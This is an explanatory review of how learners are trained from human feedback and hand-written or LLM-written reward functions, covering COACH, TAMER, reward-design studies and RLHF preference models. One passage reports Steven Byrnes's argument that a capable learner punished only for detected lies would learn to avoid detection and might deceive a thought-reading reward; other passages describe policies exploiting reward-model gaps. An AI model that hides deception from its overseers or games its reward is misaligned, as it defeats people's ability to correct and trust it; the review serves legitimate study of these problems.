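TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that a trainer will judge the same action in the same situation the same way, however the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

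Everyone then watched the dog take three walks and gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. The first two walks differed between groups, but the third was always the alright one, regardless of the feedback. The researchers compared people's reactions to the first step of the third walk, which was identical for everyone.

People gave that step an average of 9.8 after two bad walks, −18.3 after two alright walks, and −10.8 after two good ones. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, but the trainers might just have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain why one group praised the same step that the other two punished.

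Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behavior. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9 points. The second action has an advantage of about 3 when the learner almost always takes the first, but about −4 once the learner almost always takes the third. A trainer who gives feedback this way will praise the second action early on and punish it later, as animal trainers do when they raise the standard. The third action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it.

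People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. If a dog always behaves the same way, its usual action has an advantage of zero, which calls for neither reward nor punishment, yet people punished the dog that had behaved all right throughout. They punished it slightly more than the dog that had got worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. People apparently compared the dog's behavior both with its past behavior and with the route they wanted it to take.

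### How COACH learns from an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

The actor's policy gives a probability, π(s, a), to each action a in state s, and the numbers θ determine those probabilities. After feedback f, COACH makes the update

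θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for rare actions getting few chances for feedback.

The argument that COACH converges relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. It says that the return rises fastest when θ moves in the direction

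Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s under the current policy, and d(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, with later visits counting for less. A learner that follows its own policy samples states and actions in roughly the right proportions, so if the feedback equals Q(s, a), the average update points in this direction.

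Subtracting the state's value, V(s), from the feedback leaves the average policy update unchanged. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so their total cannot change, and the sum of ∇π(s, a) over all actions is zero. V(s) is the same for every action, so it multiplies this sum and adds nothing to the average update. Feedback equal to the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), therefore moves the policy in the right direction on average until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change improves it.

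This guarantee holds only if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. The advantage depends on the learner's policy, which a person can't see directly and has to estimate by watching the learner act.

### An action that the trainer praises and then ignores

TAMER and COACH differ most clearly when a trainer stops giving praise. For example, the half-trained robot in the closet picks up the slippers half the time. Its owner gives 1 point for each of the first three pick-ups, then says nothing about the next three because the robot seems to know what to do.

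Let TAMER correct half of its prediction error each time, and let COACH have a learning rate of 1 and a standard "softmax" policy, which turns a preference for each action into a probability. Knox and Stone's 2009 version of TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent, because the person may have stopped paying attention. Their later maze robots made an update at every step, so silence counted as a score of zero. Ignoring the attempts in which the robot gives up, the numbers are:

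| After | TAMER's prediction, skipping silence | TAMER's prediction, counting silence as 0 | COACH's probability of picking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback yet | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Three praises | 0.88 | 0.88 | 87% |
| Three silences | 0.88 | 0.11 | 87% |

When the owner stops praising the robot because it has learned the habit, a robot trained with COACH keeps the habit, as does one trained with the version of TAMER that ignores silence. In the version that counts silence as feedback, the predicted score for the habit falls so low that the robot will switch to another action, such as searching the shelf, if that action has a predicted score of even 0.2.

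Skipping silence doesn't fully solve the problem, because the owner may give fainter praise instead of none. Three rewards of 0.1 would lower TAMER's prediction from 0.88 to just under 0.2, and the robot would again go to the shelf. With COACH, faint praise still makes picking up the slippers slightly more likely each time.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, by giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was so much weaker than the reward TAMER had predicted that it lowered the score for staying below the score for moving.

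With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours from its camera images in less than two minutes each, while choosing an action every 33 milliseconds. To teach one of them, the trainer first got the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward that reinforced the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew what sort of feedback COACH needed, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well a beginner could train the robot.

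Both methods originally depended on hand-designed features. Warnell and others published a deep-learning version of TAMER, Deep TAMER, in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced a deep-learning version of COACH and compared it with Deep TAMER and the original COACH in the video game Minecraft, using only raw pixels as input. Each deep-learning version treats a key press the same way as its original. In many later systems, people compare two recorded behaviours instead, so they don't have to react within half a second.

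### When the trainer uses a different kind of feedback

An engineer can't be sure which kind of feedback a new user will give. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested three algorithms with three kinds of simulated trainer on an 8-by-5 grid, where the learner had to reach a goal without entering a row of bad cells. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Simulated trainer's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
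|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at the goal, −1 in bad cells | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
| The same, plus 1 for each correct move | Did badly, because it avoided finishing | Best | Nearly as good |
| The advantage | Slow, and 14% still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% never improved in 100 attempts | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for, and COACH handled the other kinds best. TAMER's failures in the last row may be partly due to how the researchers simplified it. Their update rule, as written, adds each piece of feedback to a running total, whereas the original TAMER uses it to correct a prediction.

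Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH ignores the discount factor, γ, when it learns from rewards. Suppose going right earns 10 points at once, while going left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step. Going left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, which means γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it learns to go left even when γ is below 0.6.

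Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. They prove that it converges with three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward, the advantage, and a label of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. With the first two, E-COACH provably moves towards a higher return but may stop at a local optimum.

The proof for right-or-wrong labels also assumes that the task never ends. It treats the labels as rewards and shows that a learner earns the most by always acting correctly, because it then gets 1 point at every step forever. In the corridor, where the points stop at the goal, a learner with γ = 0.9 still earns more by pacing than by walking there. E-COACH maximises the sum of its feedback, so a trainer who labels every step honestly could still teach it to stay away from the goal.

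## Writing a reward function by hand

An engineer who writes the reward function in advance doesn't have to interpret anyone's button presses, but still has to decide what deserves a reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise using the reward to specify the goal and letting the learner work out how to reach it. For the slipper robot, that means 10 points for a delivery and nothing for anything else.

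Engineers depart from this advice because a learner that rarely succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto do so themselves in the same book, giving one learner a bonus for moves it hasn't tried recently. Potential-based shaping would let engineers add hints without changing the best policy, but most pick bonuses by intuition. Of 24 experts in a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

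### A reward function that suits only one learner

Booth and colleagues studied this practice with a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in the way. The learner is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the learner isn't hungry.

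A reward function for this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. A designer following Sutton and Barto's advice would give 1 to both fed states and 0 to both hungry states. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of numbers, leaving out some that obviously rewarded the wrong thing. They trained Q-learners on each set, ranked the sets by the learners' total score during training, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again.

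The rankings of reward functions under different discount factors (γ) hardly agreed. The correlation was 0.07 between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.04 between those at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, learners accumulated about 94,000 fed steps over a training run at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some disagreement between rankings is expected. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, and the rankings under two learning rates had a correlation of only 0.11. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts. The rankings for PPO and A2C, which are closely related, had a correlation of 0.25, while the correlations for the other five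 pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. It also makes research results harder to trust. If a team adjusts a reward function until its algorithm does well, then tests a rival algorithm on the same function, the rival may lose only because nobody adjusted the function for it.

### What the experts wrote

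Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. Anyone whose learner finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain reward for being fed, but 97% of participants added hints.

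The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the plain reward. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% passed. The other 53% led to a policy that scored worse in at least some layouts.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had already tried a better one. One person's earlier function scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, while the one they submitted scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The criterion for overfitting was rather loose, because it was met if an earlier function beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the person had chosen.

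The participants had talked aloud as they worked, so the researchers could see how the mistakes arose. Most of them (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This person's reward function was:

| State | Reward |
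|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

Each number is reasonable as a judgement of one state, but the learner adds them up. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the learner gets 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, then 1 for each of about ten steps of eating before it becomes thirsty, then −1 for each of the nine steps back. That is 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. It gets 0.3 per step if it stays at the water and drinks, so the best policy is to do that forever and never eat.

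Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, but submitted a function that gave a reward of 0.5 for that state.

Knox and Stone had seen the same short-sighted scoring in people with no technical training, and the dog owners in Ho and colleagues' study did something similar. Knowing how a learner uses rewards apparently doesn't stop people from using them as grades. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward function twice, once to define the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. This would at least give engineers a fixed standard for judging the hints they give the algorithm. But Booth and colleagues tested only one small world, where the true score was easy to write down.

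### Why non-experts seemed to do better

People looked more capable in a later study, *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which asked people without AI expertise to describe a task to a robot in two ways. Participants specified a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the desk". They specified a reward function by filling in a table of points for taking each action while a given fact was true. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that needed charging.

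Fifteen people watched videos of a robot doing these tasks and tried to write specifications that would produce the same behaviour. They got 47% of the reward functions right but only 18% of the goals. Many of the wrong goals included something that was true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase it later put down. Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to show when facts stopped being true, and tested five more people. They got 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions right, a difference of one answer out of 15. In a third version, another 15 people gave points for facts without mentioning actions, and both figures were 67%.

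A separate group of 15 saw a finished specification and had to pick the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. People still preferred goals. Writing a reward function took about 80% longer, participants rated it as more work, and 87% found goals easier to specify.

These results are compatible with the experts' failures, because a correct reward function was harder to write for the experts' task, Hungry Thirsty. In Rani and colleagues' worlds, nothing happened at random and a robot couldn't get stuck in a loop, so giving points for each useful step did little harm. Most of the correct reward functions had more entries than they needed. In Hungry Thirsty, a learner can collect a small reward up to 200 times, and the same four numbers have to work wherever the food is, whereas the non-experts only had to reproduce one behaviour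 they had just seen.

The samples were also too small to show that people are equally good at both. Even in the easier versions, about a third of the reward functions were wrong.

### Tasks that no reward function can describe

Sometimes an engineer can't write a correct reward function because none exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) summarise their 2021 proof that this happens even in very small environments. The proof covers Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

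One of their examples has two states and two actions, like a robot that always passes junction 1 and then junction 2 and can turn left or right at each. The engineer wants it to turn left at exactly one junction and doesn't mind which, so the acceptable policies are left-right and right-left.

Let the rewards at junction 1 be a for left and b for right, and at junction 2 let them be c and d, already discounted. The four returns are:

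| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | a + d | Yes |
| Right, left | b + c | Yes |
| Left, left | a + c | No |
| Right, right | b + d | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The engineer therefore cannot choose numbers that give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

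The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that should pick any direction and keep going that way. The engineer can solve it by adding the robot's first choice to the state, so the reward at the second junction can depend on the turn at the first. An engineer who needs only one acceptable behaviour can instead reward left-right and ignore the alternative. The limit matters more to someone who wants to leave the choice open or rank many behaviours from best to worst.

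Abel, Dabney and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function for a small, fully known world or shows that none exists. But the method requires a complete list of acceptable policies or a ranking of behaviours, and most engineers have neither.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If engineers often write the wrong reward function, a robot might do better not to take it literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, Alice designs a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She prefers dirt and doesn't think of lava, so her function has no penalty for lava. If the robot takes this function literally and later finds lava between itself and its target, it drives into the lava.

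Their method assumes that Alice tested her function in a training world and that it worked reasonably well there. The probability that she would write a particular function, given what she really wants, is proportional to

exp(β × V)

The written reward function produces some behaviour in the training world, and V is the return of that behaviour under the designer's true reward function. The number β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The robot can use Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward function from the written one.

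Suppose Alice's true reward for a patch of lava could be −10, 0 or 10, and the robot starts by treating these as equally likely. The training world had no lava, so all three values fit the reward function she wrote equally well, and the robot remains uncertain. It does learn about grass, because the training world had grass and her function steered the robot around it.

The robot must then choose between crossing the lava and taking a detour that is four steps longer, where each step loses 1 point. If it averages the three possible values for lava, it gets 0 and still crosses, because that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it plan for the worst case, in which crossing the lava loses 10 points. The detour loses only 4, so the robot takes the detour.

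In simulations with a separate sensor for each kind of terrain, this robot reliably avoided the lava. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it went to a target that both detected. It still mostly avoided the lava when it had no lava sensor and only 50 raw measurements to work from. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a program that sorted every patch into grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned using those categories, and work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

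A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that it should ask the designer instead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot arm, which named the feature it was unsure about and then asked the user for demonstrations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The system then combines these functions as evidence about one true function.

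The Hungry Thirsty study offers some support for this approach. At least 11 of the 30 experts wrote a function that worked when the food was nearby but failed when it was far away, which is the kind of mistake the method should handle. But the method assumes that designers make random errors, while the experts tended to make the same error. A robot programmed to account for people scoring states one at a time could probably infer more from their numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors, and tests with real designers, to later work.

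### Reward functions written by language models

Another response is to let a language model do the trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated world and a short description of the task, and asked it for a reward function in Python. The system worked in rounds:

1. The model wrote 16 candidate functions.
2. A simulator trained a policy on each one and measured how well the policy did the task.
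3. The model received the best candidate, with a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions.

The model ran five rounds from each of five fresh starts, and its best reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. When it saw only the task score and not the training record, its results on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

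Ma and colleagues also had the model start from the experts' reward functions, and it improved them whether they were good or bad. The researchers suspect that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. The experts in Hungry Thirsty fit this description, since they all had the right four states but often chose the wrong numbers.

Eureka needs a separate measure of success to pick the best candidate. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) objects that anyone who can write a good measure of success could write a good reward function just as easily. This is somewhat overstated, because counting at the end how many steps a learner spent fed is easier than designing hints that help it get fed. But the objection is serious for a task like driving well, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to define it.

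Ma and colleagues tried replacing the measure with written comments. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and told the model what to change. The resulting runner was slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one Eureka produced alone. Hazra and colleagues used human judgement throughout the search. People compared pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and ticked boxes for what they liked and what needed work. A chess-style rating system turned their choices into scores, and GPT-4 altered or combined the highest-scoring functions. The resulting learners outperformed Eureka's at driving, running and opening a door with a robot hand. The final reward function is also ordinary code that an engineer can read and check.

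Newer systems mostly search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores revisions as branches of a tree. *MLREF* (2026) builds functions from a pool of reusable parts, and reports results 25.2% better than earlier methods on movement tasks and 6.6% better on object-handling tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits the task into short subtasks and rewards each stage, which is closer to a trainer's schedule.

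Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues examined reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for grid puzzles. The model repeatedly misread what the program's variables meant, or gave so many small rewards that they added up even when the learner didn't finish the task. On a puzzle with a lava gap, learners succeeded 64% of the time with no hints and 38% of the time with the model's first reward function.

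The researchers then ran short trials and flagged any function that gave high rewards even though the learner rarely succeeded. They gave the model this diagnosis and asked it to revise the function. On a puzzle where the learner had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without hints to 97.6%. On a harder puzzle, it rose from 31% with the model's first attempt to 87%.

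Much of the gain may have come from warning the model about common mistakes. When the first attempt included the same warnings, revising it gave no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across two puzzles and three models, including the stronger Claude Opus 5. The diagnosis also went wrong on running tasks, which have no clear moment of success.

### Reward design as a field of its own

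All these methods help an engineer who roughly knows what to reward. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI, argued in December 2025 that nobody knows what to reward in the most capable learners, and that reward function design should become a research field. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but largely determines what it learns to do. A program that gets 1 point for winning at Othello and −1 for losing becomes an expert at winning, but swapping the signs makes it an expert at losing. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it.

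Byrnes worries most about learners that get their ability mainly from reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants such a learner to be honest might punish it for lying, but can punish only the lies that somebody catches. A learner that avoids getting caught therefore receives the same rewards as one that avoids lying. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable learner to end up learning only to avoid getting caught, and thinks almost every reward function in use has this weakness because it responds only to outward behaviour.

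Humans may show how to avoid this problem. Someone can feel bad about a friend's suffering while the friend is far away and nobody is watching, so Byrnes thinks the brain's own reward system must respond partly to thoughts. If neuroscientists could explain how it does this, engineers might build reward functions that also depend on what a learner is thinking. Byrnes has sketched how this might work in the brain but has no finished design for a machine. Such a design would need a reliable way to read the learner's thoughts, or the learner could learn to deceive that too.

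Even a good reward function might not be enough. A learner acts on its own estimates of what is valuable, and these can differ from the rewards it would receive. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An engineer might welcome this independence in some cases and be alarmed by it in others.

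A more basic objection is that a single number at each step may be the wrong format. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of giving a learner an objective. One, the reward machine, switches between reward functions as events happen, much as a trainer moves to the next stage. Another uses logical statements with words like "always" and "until", and others keep several totals and combine them at the end.

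Many of these formats can express objectives that an ordinary reward function can't, but several fail to express objectives that another can. Subramani and colleagues found none that was both far more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. Their demanding standard required a format to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one. They argue that the full ranking matters because training often stops short of the best policy. Most systems that learn a reward function from people also produce one number per step, so they have the same limits as a function written by hand.

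## Inferring a reward function from comparisons and demonstrations

Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, but few people could say how many points each joint movement deserves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and most later systems that learn from comparisons use a version of their method.

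### From choices to a reward function

The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulated world, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system shows a person pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
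3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The third process needs a preference model, an assumption about how a person's hidden reward function produces their choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

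e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The probability that the model gives to each choice depends only on the difference between the totals, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose the slipper robot wanders around the closet in one clip and picks up the slippers in the other. An untrained reward model gives the first clip 2 points and the second 1 point, so it predicts a 73% chance that the owner will prefer the wandering. The owner picks the second clip, to which the model gave only 27%, and the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. To reduce it, training lowers the first total and raises the second, each in proportion to the error of 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the totals become 1.63 and 1.37, and the model now gives the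 owner's choice a 43% chance. (A real system changes the network's parameters, which also changes its predictions for similar clips.)

Under this formula, accidentally choosing the clip with the lower total can produce a large loss. If the totals differ by 10 points, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one choice to about 3.

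The researchers hired contractors, described each task to them in a sentence or two, and found that each comparison took three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, learners trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour.

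In the driving game Enduro, a learner that acts at random rarely passes another car. The contractors gave useful hints by preferring clips that showed any progress towards passing, and the learner trained on their choices did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

When the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people correct such behaviour once it appeared.

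### What people compare when they choose

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the rewards inside the two clips, an assumption known as the partial-return model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where each clip starts and ends. They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a world without randomness or discounting, it is

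regret = V\*(start) − [reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is a state's value under the best policy. A clip made up entirely of best actions has a regret of zero. The regret model uses the Bradley-Terry formula as before, but puts minus the regret in place of the total reward.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for driving onto a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts five moves away, so the best possible return is 45. Two clips each show the van making two moves from the start, in the wrong direction onto a coin in one and towards the destination in the other.

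| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, to the coin | −1 | 43 | 3 |
| Towards the destination | −2 | 47 | 0 |

The partial-return model gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the trip to the coin. The regret model gives a 95% chance that they prefer the other clip, which seems more plausible for anyone who knows where the van is going.

Luck also affects the two models differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the partial return is high, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. In worlds with randomness, Knox and colleagues define regret as minus the sum of the clip's advantages under the best policy, so it measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

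COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but one measured against the learner's current behaviour. Regret is measured against the best behaviour, so a correct step has zero regret however often the learner has taken it. The regret model therefore doesn't predict that people will stop praising a habit once the learner has mastered it.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people who had learned to play a delivery game like this one, with the points described as dollars. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The two models' losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the choices people made. The regret model fits better, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices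 unexplained.

The difference matters more when there is little data. When the researchers divided the choices into small training sets, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return model. With large sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but the partial-return model did so only with a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than driving at random.

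The regret model has its own weakness, because it assumes people can recognise the best action when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this hard in the delivery game, and the model still did better. It may do worse when the person knows little about the task.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A system built on the partial-return model fits numbers whose sum over each clip explains people's choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers are advantages, though the system's designers think they are rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when the system then treats these advantages as rewards and maximises their sum.

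Using the learned advantages as rewards does no harm if they are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest possible total from any state is 0, and a learner gets it only by always taking a best action. The discount factor makes no difference, because accepting a loss now never leads to a gain later. Using V\* as the potential for a shaping reward would give the same numbers. This may partly explain why the partial-return model works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

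Treating learned advantages as rewards wastes effort, because a learner with exact advantages has no need to plan ahead. Planning ahead also makes errors in the advantages more dangerous. Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, stepping forward has an advantage of 0 and stepping back has an advantage of −2. If every learned advantage is 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. A robot that always picks the action with the higher advantage still walks to the goal. A robot that maximises the total gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, so it does that forever. The error in the learned advantages created this positive reward cycle, and the person's choices contained no such mistake.

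An error like this is easy to make because comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule it out. Adding 1.5 to every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the predicted choice doesn't change. The system can detect the error only if some clips end early, because a clip that reaches the goal after one step includes the extra 1.5 once, while a clip that runs for three steps includes it three times.

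Christiano and colleagues rebuilt their tasks so that attempts never ended early, because an ending can itself reveal what the task is. Knox and colleagues suspect that other researchers use fixed-length tasks partly because the partial-return model performs so badly when length varies.

### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer so that they fit a preference model, rather than looking for a better model as researchers usually do. Everyone in their experiments first learned the rewards of a game, usually the delivery game, so that the groups would differ only in how they turned those rewards into choices.

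In the first experiment, people saw each clip's total reward or its regret on the screen, without any instruction to use it. In the second, they learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it with feedback. In a follow-up, people received the same training, then made their choices in a new game about a spaceship, with different rewards. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on total reward, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

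The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
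| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had a large effect, but it isn't practical because it requires the true reward function, which is what the system is trying to learn. Training people worked about as well in the same game, but in the new game it helped only with total reward. People trained to use regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate it. Their choices also already fitted regret fairly well without training. Rewording the question moved people towards total reward by about ten percentage points and had no measurable effect for regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the question about decision-making reduced the fit with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this could be due to chance.

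The regret model also matched the control groups' choices better than total reward did in all four experiments. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those trained on regret gave an average rating of 6.3 out of 7, while those trained on total reward gave 4.2.

These results rest on few people. Each trained group had only ten people, who together made about 500 choices, and the statistical tests treat those choices as independent. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the rewording experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. A company that hired people to compare clips might get the same proportion of confused answers and have no test to identify them.

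More consistent answers usually led to better reward functions, but not always. People trained to compare total reward did so reliably in the delivery game, yet the partial-return model learned poor reward functions from their choices. Few of the randomly generated clips ended early, so even reliable choices didn't show whether the reward for every step was too high or too low. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early improved the results.

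### Ratings that keep their order

A person comparing two bad clips can call them equal but can't say that both are bad. Ratings allow this. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".

R4 takes one clip from each rating class, predicts the return of each, and ranks the clips by these predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its rating. If three clips are rated 1, 2 and 0 but ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks because ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers and so provide no useful gradient for training.

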